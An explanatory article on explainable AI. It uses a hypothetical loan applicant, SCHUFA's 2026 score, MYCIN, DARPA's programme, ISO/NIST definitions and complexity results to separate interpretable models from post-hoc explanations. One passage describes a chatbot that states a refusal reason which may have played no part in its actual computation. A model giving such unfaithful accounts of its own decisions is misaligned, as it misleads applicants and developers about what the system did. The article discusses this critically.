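# Explainable AI: what the term covers, from interpretable algorithms to the influence of training data

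## What a trained model is and what can be asked about it

Explainable AI refers to artificial intelligence systems whose results people can account for, and to research aimed at building them. In a stricter sense, it means interpretable algorithms, whose computations their builders and users can follow. Interest in both grew with machine learning, the approach behind most present-day AI. In machine learning, a person collects examples and runs a procedure that works out rules from them, instead of writing the rules directly as in ordinary programming. A bank can therefore have a program that rates its customers even though nobody at the bank decided how much a missed payment should count.

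### From past records to a score

A lender that wants to rate loan applicants with a trained model starts from training data, in this case records of what it knew about past customers when they applied and whether they repaid their loans. A learning algorithm, the procedure that turns training data into a model, searches these records for a rule that would have predicted the repayments well. The result is a trained model, a fixed computation that turns pieces of information about a new applicant, called features, into an output such as a score. The model usually runs without the records, but some models still need them. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, keeps the records and compares each new case with the most similar old ones. As Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) point out in *Interpretable to Whom?*, deleting a person's record changes such a model at once, while a neural network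 stays the same until someone retrains it.

In symbols, the training data are pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where xᵢ lists the features of past customer i and yᵢ is what that customer went on to do. The learning algorithm looks for a function f that keeps the gap between f(xᵢ) and yᵢ small across all the pairs. This f is the trained model, and its output for a new applicant x is f(x). Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, separates two dependences. The output depends on the input, since a different x might have given a different f(x). The function f depends on the training data and the fitting procedure, since different records might have given a different f. He notes that most technical methods of explanation deal with how the output depends on the input, and few with how the model depends on its data.

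Everyday speech uses the word "algorithm" both for the trained model, as in "the algorithm turned me down," and for the learning algorithm that produced it, as in "the algorithm learns from data." *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) calls the trained model the "screener" and uses "trainer" for whatever produces it, including the human choices involved.

The double meaning of "algorithm" matters when someone asks a company to disclose its algorithm. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, holds data on more than 68 million people and names two learning algorithms as its scoring methods, logistic regression and gradient tree boosting. Logistic regression finds a weight for each feature and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Gradient tree boosting adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A customer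 can't work out from these names how much a missed payment affects their score. In logistic regression, the list of weights is the trained model, and a customer could have it without knowing how the agency arrived at it. People who talk about explaining "the algorithm" nearly always mean the trained model.

People choose the past cases used to train a model, the outcome it should predict and the features it may use. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police force that ranks job applicants. If the makers choose arrests as the outcome, the model will rank people likely to make many arrests above people likely to get on well with the neighbourhood. After these choices, training uses the data to set the weight of each feature. If left-handed officers have done as well as right-handed ones, handedness gets no weight. The makers then check the model on records they kept out of the training.

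Past decisions also limit the data available for training. A lender can observe repayment only for the applicants it approved, so it has no repayment records for rejected applicants when it trains its next model.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the trained model follows mechanically from what its makers put in, and that the training procedure is in a sense the opposite of a black box. The argument depends on the makers having stored the data, the procedure and the model for an inspector to examine, and the paper sets aside systems that retrain constantly. Within those limits, it is a good argument about where a model comes from. But makers who understand the training procedure perfectly well can still produce a model that none of them can understand as a whole.

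### Anna's refusal

Suppose a small lender has trained a model to score loan applicants. An applicant gets 2 points for a yearly income of at least 30,000 and 1 point for an account older than two years, and loses 3 points for a missed payment in the last year. The lender approves anyone with 1 point or more. Its staff chose the three features, and the learning algorithm set the points from the records of past customers.

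Anna has the income, one missed payment and an old account. Her score is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, and the lender refuses her. She might now want to know several quite different things.

She might ask how the model computes any score at all. The three rules and the cut-off are the complete answer, and it is the same for her as for everybody else. Since each feature is a matter of yes or no, there are only eight possible applicants, and a page has room for everything the model will ever do:

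| Income of at least 30,000 | Missed payment in the last year | Account older than two years | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | 3 | approve |
| yes | no | no | 2 | approve |
| no | no | yes | 1 | approve |
| no | no | no | 0 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 0 | refuse (Anna) |
| yes | yes | no | −1 | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | −2 | refuse |
| no | yes | no | −3 | refuse |

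This layout shows that the score is harsher than it looks, because nobody with a missed payment gets a loan, whatever else is true of them.

Or she might ask why the model gave her this particular score, which is a question about one case. She gained 3 points, lost 3, and ended one short of the cut-off. A clerk could tell her so in a sentence without mentioning what happens to applicants with low incomes.

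A further, more practical question is what would have changed the decision. Without the missed payment, Anna would have had 3 points and received the loan. A higher salary would not have helped, because she already has the 2 points for income and would get no more even at 300,000 a year. An older account would not have helped either. Because the rule counts only missed payments from the past year, she could also get the loan by waiting, provided she pays on time and the lender keeps the same model.

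Finally, she might ask which past customers' records made the penalty 3 and not 1. With a penalty of 1 she would have scored 2, and even with a penalty of 2 she would have scored 1 and got the loan. The penalty was set by comparing past customers who had missed payments with those who had not, and some of their records may have affected it more than others. She can't tell which ones from the three rules, because another lender with different customers might have ended up with exactly the same rules.

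So the questions about how the model scores people, why Anna got 0 and what would have changed the decision all concern the algorithm, in the sense of the trained model. Anyone with a pencil, the three rules and Anna's details could answer them even if the lender had burned its archive. The question about the size of the penalty concerns the data, and to answer it one needs the old records and the learning algorithm as well. (Different records might of course have changed Anna's result too. But people who ask what would have changed a decision usually have in mind a different applicant in front of the same model.)

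### A real score with published points

SCHUFA's new score is built in much the same way. *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas) describes how the agency cut the roughly 250 data attributes of its older scoring to twelve criteria on 17 March 2026. Each criterion carries points, which SCHUFA adds up to a total between 100 and 999. On the payment default criterion, a person with no defaults on record gets 264 points, while a person who has just settled one gets 100, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. SCHUFA calculates no score while a default remains unsettled. SCHUFA says people will be able to work out their own score without statistical expertise.

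Like Anna, a consumer can use these points to see how the total is calculated, find the criterion that lowered it, and work out what would raise it. The points don't explain why a freshly settled default lowers the score by 164 points rather than 60. Such numbers generally come from data about other people. For its older industry scores, SCHUFA says that it assigns each person to statistical groups of people who had similar data in the past. A consumer can't tell from the published points which of those people affected which number.

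Some consumers have run into this gap. In *Der neue SCHUFA-Score*, the German consumer federation vzbv (2026) analysed complaints that local advice centres received between March and May 2026. One person complaining about the effect of moving house asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Others objected that the score marks people down for switching to a cheaper bank account or for never having needed a credit card. The federation picked out striking cases, so they don't show how common such complaints are. Some people still could not tell which factors had lowered their rating and got only general replies when they asked, so the published points had not settled even the questions about the algorithm for everyone.

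The person with the flat is also asking whether a lender ought to hold a house move against somebody, a question Anna's list leaves out. If SCHUFA could show exactly how past customers who moved house had repaid their debts, that would explain where the points came from, but the question of whether a lender ought to use them cannot be answered from the model or the data.

### Black boxes, and for whom

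A model is a black box to a person who cannot follow its computation. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it may be proprietary.

Secrecy is the simpler of these. If Anna's lender kept its three rules secret, they would be a black box to her, even though a child could understand them once they were disclosed. SCHUFA's scoring was secret for years. In 2022 the agency released an online simulator with 1,800 combinations of answers, which showed roughly how the main factors worked, but the German technology site Basic Thinking (2022) reported that the exact formula remained secret, officially to prevent manipulation. The worry has some basis. Tomsett and colleagues observe that an applicant wants to know what to change to get a better score, and that a lender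 may fear this knowledge because it would help people game the system.

The same model can be a black box to one person and plain to another. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) adopts a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which Zednik reads as the steps or states that one could cite to explain the output. SCHUFA's formula was opaque to consumers in 2022 but not to the staff who maintained it, and the points published in 2026 have made at least the new score less opaque to consumers.

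The people involved have different roles. Creators build or train the model. Users act on its outputs; at Anna's lender, these are the clerk who types in her details and the manager who set the policy on whom to approve. Anna is an affected person, someone the model helps make decisions about. The past customers whose records were used in training are another group, which may include Anna if she has borrowed there before. Regulators may later inspect the whole arrangement.

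These people need different knowledge, and much of it has little to do with the inside of the model. In Zednik's version of the loan example, the clerk has to know to enter the date of birth with the year first, and the decision-maker has to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. A regulator needs to find out whether the model has learned to treat a foreign birthplace as a sign of higher risk.

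The distinction between a model's creators and its users is clearest when a firm buys the model from another company. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of British financial firms in which 75% were already using AI and outside suppliers had provided a third of all applications. Nearly half of the firms using AI said they had only a "partial understanding" of it, and Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* names bought-in systems as one of the causes. These figures come from the firms that use the systems, so they don't show how well the suppliers understand their own products. A supplier of Anna's score would understand it completely, but a supplier of a large neural network might not understand it much better than its customers do.

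The reason is complexity, which disclosure does not remove. A neural network passes numbers through many layers of simple calculations. The learning algorithm sets the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how strongly each calculation counts in the next. Large networks have billions of parameters. The developer can read out every one, and some developers let anyone download the full set. But a person reading one parameter per second without stopping would need nearly 32 years to read the first billion.

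Even reading every parameter in a network would not be enough to understand it. In Anna's score, the −3 means that every applicant with a missed payment loses three points, regardless of the rest of the application. A single parameter in a network has no such fixed meaning, because its effect depends on many other parameters and on the input. Zednik adds that networks often learn abstract properties of their training examples that do not correspond neatly to individual parameters, so the complete list of values may not be what explains them. He notes that developers typically have that list already and are often the first to ask for further explanation.

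## How the label "explainable AI" has been used

Programs that could explain their own conclusions existed decades before the name "explainable AI". The best known is MYCIN, a research system from the 1970s that advised doctors on which organism was causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. Its knowledge came from medical experts rather than training data, as if-then rules that each had a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. Under one rule, an organism that is round and gram-negative (a result of a staining test) counts as Neisseria with a strength of 0.8.

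### From MYCIN to DARPA

MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe had given the program a command that displayed the LISP code for the rule behind the question on the screen. The research group realised that an English version of the rule would partly justify the question to a doctor.

The finished MYCIN system worked backwards from goals, as Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could settle the identity, then for the facts those rules needed. It kept a tree of these goals and the rules it had tried for each. A doctor could type WHY to move one step up the tree or HOW to move down it. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, a doctor who typed WHY saw rule 37, which used the answer to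 work out the organism's family. A second WHY brought up rule 3, which used the family to work out the exact organism. A doctor who asked how the program knew the result of the staining test got the reply "You said so", with the number of the question the doctor had answered.

These answers matched what the program had computed, because MYCIN displayed the same rules it used to reach its conclusion. But when William Clancey tried to teach medical students with them, he found that "the justifications of MYCIN's rules lie outside of the rule base," as he wrote in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published in 1983. His tutoring program, GUIDON, could show a student MYCIN's rule against prescribing tetracycline to patients under eight. It could not explain that the drug builds up in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, because nobody had put that into the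 rule. The rules also didn't record why MYCIN asked its questions in a particular order. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first.

Clancey also found that doctors who believed and followed a rule very often could not explain why it was correct. Ten years later, *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) described justifications for rules as design rationales that people construct after the fact. They help others interpret and improve a rule, but they don't prove it correct.

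Anna's three rules also don't explain why a missed payment lowers the score by 3 points, though the reason here lies mostly in the training data rather than in physiology.

The name came later, and was first used for part of a training game for US Army officers. In Full Spectrum Command, which van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso describe in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (2004), the player commands about 120 simulated soldiers. A program breaks each order into smaller tasks, down to the movements of individual soldiers. Players who could not see these steps might feel that their orders made no difference, or blame the AI for their own mistakes. So after each mission a player could replay the action, click on a soldier and choose a question from a menu. The developers gave the name "Explainable AI" to the component that answered. It worked from the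 mission log and was separate from the program that moved the soldiers, which relied on tasks that programmers had written by hand and not on machine learning.

The name spread with a much larger project from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA published a call for proposals on 10 August 2016. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), cites both the early work on MYCIN and the army game, and attributes the difficulty of explaining AI systems partly to AI's success. Older systems could produce a trace of their inference steps, while newer, more effective ones build models in "their own internal representations". DARPA wanted a four-year programme, with tests on two kinds of task: picking out events in multimedia data and controlling a simulated autonomous system. The intended user was someone like an intelligence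 analyst who has to decide whether to act on a recommendation. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) specifies that this user is an expert in the subject but knows little about machine learning.

The call suggested three strategies. Under "deep explanation", researchers would alter neural networks so that they learned features people could recognise, or train a second network to generate explanations. "Interpretable models" meant learning simpler or more structured models, such as lists of rules. "Model induction" meant experimenting on any model as a black box and inferring an approximate model that people could understand. DARPA also allowed methods that generate stories to "rationalize" what a system had done. Within this one programme, the label "explainable AI" could therefore cover both a short list of rules and a plausible story about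 a black box.

Some later critics describe the programme as narrower than the one DARPA asked for. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, write that it funded post-hoc techniques like LIME, which scores how much each feature contributed to an output, and that interpretable designs became "somewhat of an afterthought". But DARPA's call for proposals lists interpretable models beside the other two strategies, and cites LIME as an existing example. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, likewise give the aim as systems "whose learned models and decisions can be understood" by their users. The critics may still be right about the programme's effect on other researchers, which can't be judged from a call for proposals. DARPA did expect the most explainable models to be less accurate, an assumption that Rudin disputes.

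### Three uses of one name

The broadest current use of "explainable AI" covers everything that helps people understand AI systems, whether the model is simple enough to read or needs a separate explanation. DARPA used the term this way, as does IEEE's *Explainable AI*, an overview that puts scoring systems and shallow decision trees in one branch of the field and post-hoc explanations in another. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for describing how different methods generate explanations, also covers both branches.

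Other writers treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) collects definitions from thirteen works, including Miller (2019), who writes, "I equate 'interpretability' with 'explainability'." If an interpretable model is one whose own computation a person can follow, then explainable AI in this sense consists of interpretable algorithms. Adadi and Berrada (2018), also in the collection, come close to this usage when they describe interpretable systems as explainable if humans can understand their operations.

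People who treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms can still disagree about which systems the words cover. Lipton (2018) counts post-hoc explanations as a form of interpretability, and Miller follows him. Someone who treats the words as synonyms and accepts Lipton's classification is therefore using them in the broad sense. The strict sense also requires that "interpretable" refer to the model's own computation.

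A third group reserves "explainable AI" for post-hoc explanation. In the 2019 version of the paper against explaining black boxes, Rudin uses "explainable" machine learning to mean building a second model to explain the first. Afroogh and colleagues define the field as explaining black boxes with a "second approximate model or variable importance measure". They offer this as a working definition and acknowledge that others use the term more broadly.

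Anna's three-rule score is a clear example of explainable AI in the strict sense, but it doesn't meet the post-hoc definition, because nobody needs a second model to understand it. Afroogh and colleagues write that if the second model matched the original completely, the original would no longer be a black box but "simply an interpretable model". People who use the post-hoc definition therefore exclude the algorithms that others call explainable AI.

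This can make people seem to disagree when they don't. A regulator who wants lenders to use only explainable AI and a researcher who wants them to stop using it might both be happy with Anna's score. Afroogh and colleagues propose more research on how models work internally as one way of moving beyond explainable AI, but anyone who uses the term broadly would count that research as explainable AI.

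Part of the argument also follows from the post-hoc definition, whatever the experiments show. Afroogh and colleagues exclude any case where the explanation is known to match the model completely, so every remaining explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Their claim that the field has gone wrong therefore needs evidence about particular methods. They cite some, including a review of 34 systems from 2019 to 2021 which found that most gave shallow explanations that users could not interact with.

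### What the official definitions let in

Standards bodies have not settled on one definition of explainability. ISO and IEC, which write joint international standards for information technology, published three different definitions in five years. The first is in TR 29119-11, a technical report on testing AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2020). The second is in the terminology standard 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022), and the technology trade association ITI (2022) restates it. The third is in TS 6254, a specification on explainability and interpretability (ISO/IEC, 2025). In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out four principles of explainable AI, which IEEE summarises.

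| Document | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020) | Some "level of understanding" of the way a system "came up with a given result" |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), as restated by ITI | A system that can "express important factors influencing the AI system results" so that humans understand them |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) | A property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" |
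| NIST's four principles, as summarised by IEEE | Evidence for outputs; explanations that mean something to their audience; explanations that accurately reflect the process behind the output; a system that keeps to the conditions it was designed for and signals when it reaches its limits |

The 2020 definition concerns how much people understand, but it sets no minimum and does not specify which people. The 2022 definition requires the system to express the factors. The 2025 definition drops that requirement, so a model that people can read for themselves is enough. Because the 2025 definition refers to a given audience, the same system can be explainable to its developers but not to its customers.

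Anna's score easily meets the 2020 and 2025 definitions. Under the 2022 wording, the score would express no factors if the lender printed only "refused", but adding the three lines of points to the letter would fix this. NIST's last principle is harder to satisfy, because the score produces a result for every applicant, including someone newly arrived from abroad whose history is nothing like that of the lender's past customers. The three rules are easy to follow, but none of them signals that the score may not suit such a person.

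Now suppose the lender replaces the score with a large neural network and adds a feature attribution, which gives each feature a share of the credit for an output. This closely fits the 2022 wording, which requires the important factors but not how the model combines them. Under the 2020 report, a good attribution would improve people's understanding of a particular result but do much less for interpretability, which the report defines separately as a "level of understanding how the underlying (AI) technology works". The network could also count as explainable under the 2025 specification, but it would lack what the specification calls intrinsic interpretability. According to a note there, a decision process held in millions of parameters is not usually intelligible. NIST's principles also require the attribution to accurately reflect what the network did, which the lender would have to test.

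Suppose a chatbot refuses Anna's loan application and writes that her missed payment was the reason. That would be a sensible reason to refuse a loan, but it might have played no part in the computation that produced the refusal. If so, the statement would fail NIST's accuracy test. On a natural reading, it also would not meet the 2020 and 2022 definitions, because people would not learn how the system "came up with" the result or which factors were "influencing" it.

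The chatbot's statement could count as an explanation under the 2025 specification, which allows either a "rationale" or a "justification". A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision, while a justification only has to be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not it affected the system. If a missed payment is enough to refuse a loan, the chatbot has given a justification even if the model ignored the payment. The specification states that explanations for end users "can optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness" to the system's inner workings, so the trade-off appears to be deliberate. Such an explanation may help an applicant who wants to know what to work on, but a developer looking for a fault could waste a lot of time on a reason the system never used.

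### How people in the field use the words

The specification also notes that some circles use "interpretability" to mean explainability, and it does not distinguish the two. Many specialists also use the terms interchangeably, at least some of the time. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people from companies and universities who worked on explaining language software. Seven said that the terms were interchangeable. Yet ten tied explainability to a model's outputs, and ten tied interpretability to understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. At least two of the seven who called the terms interchangeable must therefore also have tied interpretability to understanding the model itself.

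The sample is small, and the researchers had to contact 94 experts to recruit the 15 participants. All 15 used methods such as LIME that alter an input and measure how the output changes. People who use such methods at work may be more inclined than others to associate explainability with outputs. Dhaini and colleagues also found that practitioners used the terms more consistently than academics did, but that comparison is weak because the study included only five or six academics (the paper gives both figures).

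One participant's example of interpretability was understanding "how model's weights are updated", which describes the learning algorithm rather than the trained model. When discussing machine learning, the 2020 ISO/IEC report likewise uses "algorithm" to mean the learning algorithm.

Larger reviews of the literature describe similar confusion. Zhang, An and colleagues reviewed 100 articles reporting studies with users in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025). They note that researchers often use interpretability, understandability and transparency as synonyms for explainability, and that the field lacks a unified working definition. Zhong finds that even writers who separate interpretability from explainability disagree about which one implies the other. Some hold that a model has to be interpretable before anyone can explain it, while others hold that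 every explainable model is interpretable but some interpretable models don't yield valid explanations.

Writers sometimes use "explainability" and "interpretability" in opposite senses. The 2020 ISO/IEC report connects explainability with a particular result and interpretability with the underlying technology. By contrast, Broniatowski (2021), whose definitions Zschech and colleagues include in their collection, uses "explanation" for an accurate description of the mechanism behind an output, and "interpretation" for relating the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals.

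Narrower terms avoid most of these problems. From here on, "explainable AI" on its own means the whole field, as in DARPA's call. An "interpretable model" is one whose computation a person can follow without a second model to explain it. Explainable AI in the strict sense means models of this kind. A "post-hoc explanation" is an account of a model's output, produced by a separate procedure after training. Anna's score is an interpretable model, while the network that replaced it is a black box with a post-hoc explanation. The chatbot's reasons come from the same model as its decision, so they are a "self-explanation", the term Afroogh and colleagues use for a language model's account of its own outputs.

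## When a person can follow a model's computation

The definition of an interpretable model doesn't specify what it takes to follow a computation. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers often called models interpretable without defining the word, and distinguished three properties they might mean. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that someone could put into words. The third property, algorithmic transparency, means that people understand how the learning algorithm searches for a model. They may also be able to prove that it will settle on a single solution, even for new data.

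Anna's loan score is easy to simulate because computing it takes only a short sum. It is also decomposable, because parts such as "minus 3 for a missed payment in the last year" have a plain meaning.

Whether it has algorithmic transparency depends on how the lender chose the points, which the three rules don't show. Suppose the learning algorithm keeps the cut-off at 1 and allows each feature any whole number of points from −5 to 5. That makes 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 possible scores. A computer can try them all on the old records and keep the one with the fewest wrong decisions. Anybody can understand this procedure, and it always finds the best score, though several may tie. A penalty of 4 or 5 for a missed payment would lead to the same decisions as a penalty of 3, so the lender would need a rule for breaking ties.

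*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) use "algorithmic transparency" differently from Lipton, to mean that people can understand the procedure by which the trained model gets from input to output. The word "algorithm" has again shifted from the learning algorithm to the trained model. Following a trained model doesn't require algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense. Doctors could follow MYCIN's rules even though it had no learning algorithm.

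Following a computation therefore has two parts, simulatability and decomposability, which researchers can test separately. In a survey for *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), people chose a formula's output from several options, which tests simulatability. They also answered questions about how the formula behaves when one of its variables changes, which tests decomposability.

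### How interpretable models reach an output

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports no consensus on what makes a model interpretable, but general agreement that people can understand several commonly discussed types of model if the models have few parameters.

A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in leaves, each of which holds an output. Anna's lender could replace its score with a tree that has four leaves. The first question is whether the applicant missed a payment in the last year. Applicants who did are refused. Of the rest, those with an income of at least 30,000 are approved, and those with less are approved only if their account is older than two years. This tree makes the same decision as the score for all eight possible applicants, and Anna reaches her leaf after one question.

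A rule list consists of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits decides the case. The lender's policy would look like this:

1. If the applicant missed a payment in the last year, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is at least 30,000, approve.
3. Otherwise, if the account is older than two years, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

The order is part of the model. If the lender swapped the first two rules, Anna would get the loan because of her income.

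Anna's original score and SCHUFA's new one are both scoring systems. Hospitals use such systems too, for example to estimate an intensive-care patient's risk of dying. Unlike the tree and the rule list, Anna's score shows how close she came to approval.

A generalized additive model has a curve for each feature in place of fixed points. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, write it as

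f(x) = β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + … + βₖfₖ(xₖ)

where each fᵢ is the curve for one feature and the β's are constants. Suppose the lender's income curve starts at 0 points for 20,000 and climbs by one point for every further 10,000, up to a maximum of 3. The penalty for a missed payment starts at 3 points and shrinks by a quarter of a point each month. An old account still earns 1 point. If Anna earns 40,000 and missed her payment four months ago, she gets 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, which is enough for the loan. In the original score, her penalty would have stayed at 3 points for a full year and then vanished overnight.

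The curves can come from simple formulas or from small neural networks, one for each feature. A person can't follow the calculations inside such a network, but each network has only one input, so the lender can plot its output as a curve. A clerk can then read the points for each feature off its chart and add them up.

A nearest-neighbour model decides a new case by a majority vote among the most similar stored cases. Suppose the lender keeps five old records and measures similarity by how many features differ. One past customer matches Anna on all three features and defaulted. Two others each differ from her on one feature; one defaulted and the other repaid. The remaining two each differ on two features, and both repaid. If the model uses the three nearest customers, it refuses Anna the loan because two of them defaulted. If it uses all five, it approves the loan because three of them repaid.

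People often call nearest-neighbour models self-interpretable, because one can explain a result by pointing to the neighbours. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) calls this view "overly simplistic". When the data has hundreds of features, a person who sees the neighbours may still not know which similarities mattered. In the paper's example, a model recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels. Showing that an image of a 4 resembles another 4 is less informative than showing which 13 pixels would have to change for the model to classify it as a 9.

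### Four hard cases

A person can't necessarily follow a model just because it is a tree or a linear model. In a tree with 1,024 leaves, reaching any one leaf may take only ten questions, so a clerk could work through a single loan application in a minute or two. But nobody could keep all 1,024 paths in mind and say in general whom the lender turns down. Lipton notes that there may therefore be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for a single case. Researchers who want people to understand a whole tree usually limit its depth, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* does.

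A linear model with ten thousand features has the opposite problem. The operation is simple, because a person only has to multiply each feature by its weight and add the results, but at ten seconds per feature it would take nearly 28 hours. (If the features are words and an application contains only forty of them, forty weights are enough.) Each weight has a clear arithmetical meaning, but what people can learn from it about the world may vary. In Lipton's example, the weight for vaccination in a model of flu risk might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity, presumably because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated.

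Suppose a formula approves any applicant for whom 2a − b is at least 1, where a and b are numbers that an earlier program computed from thousands of bank transactions. The formula is simulatable, because a person can easily work out the result from a and b. But if nobody can say what a and b measure, it is not decomposable, and nobody can tell what sort of applicant it favours or whether it is in effect a test of where people live.

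A model's user may also be unable to follow it even though its creator can. A statistician who builds a logistic regression knows that a weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of the outcome. A clerk who has never learned about logarithms could have the same list of weights and be unable to work out one applicant's score. A short course or a better form might be enough for the clerk to follow the model, without any change to the model itself.

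Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that large ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network. This seems right, but it gives no general way to compare types of model.

### What complexity theory adds

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) aims to compare types of model without relying on anyone's judgement. It examines how much work a computer needs to do to answer specific questions about a model's decisions. It defines one type of model as more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if that question is easier for a computer to answer about the first type.

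Anna's refusal illustrates these questions. The smallest number of features that would have to change for her to get the loan is one, the missed payment. The smallest set of her features that guarantees a refusal, whatever the others are, contains only the missed payment, since nobody with a missed payment gets a loan. Of the four possible applicants with a sufficient income, two get a loan.

With three yes-or-no features, a computer can check all eight possible applicants, but fifty features give about a million billion, so it matters whether there is a faster method than checking every one. In the table, "fast" means that there is a method whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the model. "Hard" means that there is no such method, assuming that some standard problems are as difficult as they look, which most computer scientists believe.

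| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the decision? | fast | fast | hard |
| Does a given set of features guarantee the decision? | fast | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | hard | fast | harder still |
| How many possible applicants does the model approve, given some fixed features? | fast | hard | hard |

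To find the fewest features that must change to flip a linear model's decision, a computer can rank the features by how strongly they pushed towards that decision. If changing the top three does not flip it, changing any other three will not either. Counting approvals has no equally simple method, but it is fast if the weights are small whole numbers, so the points in a scoring system speed up the count for a computer as well as making scores easier for a clerk to work out.

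The results support the common belief that neural networks are less interpretable than trees and linear models, but they don't show that either trees or linear models are more interpretable overall. Later work has found more cases where the ranking of these two reverses. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) studied how hard it is to find the smallest set of features that guarantees a model's output for every possible input. This is hard for linear models and fast for trees, whereas explaining a single decision is fast for linear models and hard for trees.

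Combining simple models can also make the questions hard. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025), the questions are already hard for two linear models that vote together, but remain manageable for a handful of trees. They are hard for large collections of trees even when each tree is tiny, which matters for gradient tree boosting, one of SCHUFA's methods. For generalized additive models, Bassan and colleagues found that the smallest guaranteeing set is fast to compute when each feature has only a few possible values. It becomes hard to compute when features such as income vary continuously and neural networks supply the curves, because the computer has to find each curve's highest and lowest points. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) adds that if the model also has terms that combine even a few features at a time, finding that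 set is as hard in the worst case as it is for an ordinary neural network.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) shows that the smallest change can be hard even to approximate, and discusses what this means for lawmakers who want to require such explanations. But "hard" describes the worst case. Barceló and colleagues answered some of the theoretically hard questions about nearest-neighbour models in under two minutes, for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of records.

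The theory also measures a computer's work, not a person's. The linear model with ten thousand features scores very well because a computer can almost instantly find the smallest change to the input that would alter any decision. This helps an applicant who wants to know what to change, but it doesn't let anyone follow the whole computation. The 2020 paper acknowledges this and offers its measure as a formal counterpart to a subjective idea, not a definition of it.

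### What happened when people tried

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people recruited online to work through models by hand. Each participant got a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three nodes in its hidden layer, trained on made-up data with two to five features. Participants worked out whether each model's output was yes or no, and then what it would be after a small change to one input. For the regression and the network, a form led them through every multiplication and addition. The researchers analysed answers from the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had really tried.

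| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would have produced about 50% in the first two columns and 25% in the last. The models rank in the order usually expected, but the scores are low. More than a third of people failed at least one of two questions about a decision tree, the model researchers most often cite as easy to follow.

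Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model. In one of their trees, a path of five steps takes 17 operations and a path of ten steps takes 32. People took longer as the count rose. They also made more mistakes with trees, but accuracy showed no clear trend for the regression and the network. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations, but the study had no trees or regressions of that size, so the cause could be the number of operations or something about networks. Earlier studies by Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants, found that more complicated rules slowed people down but did not clearly make them less accurate.

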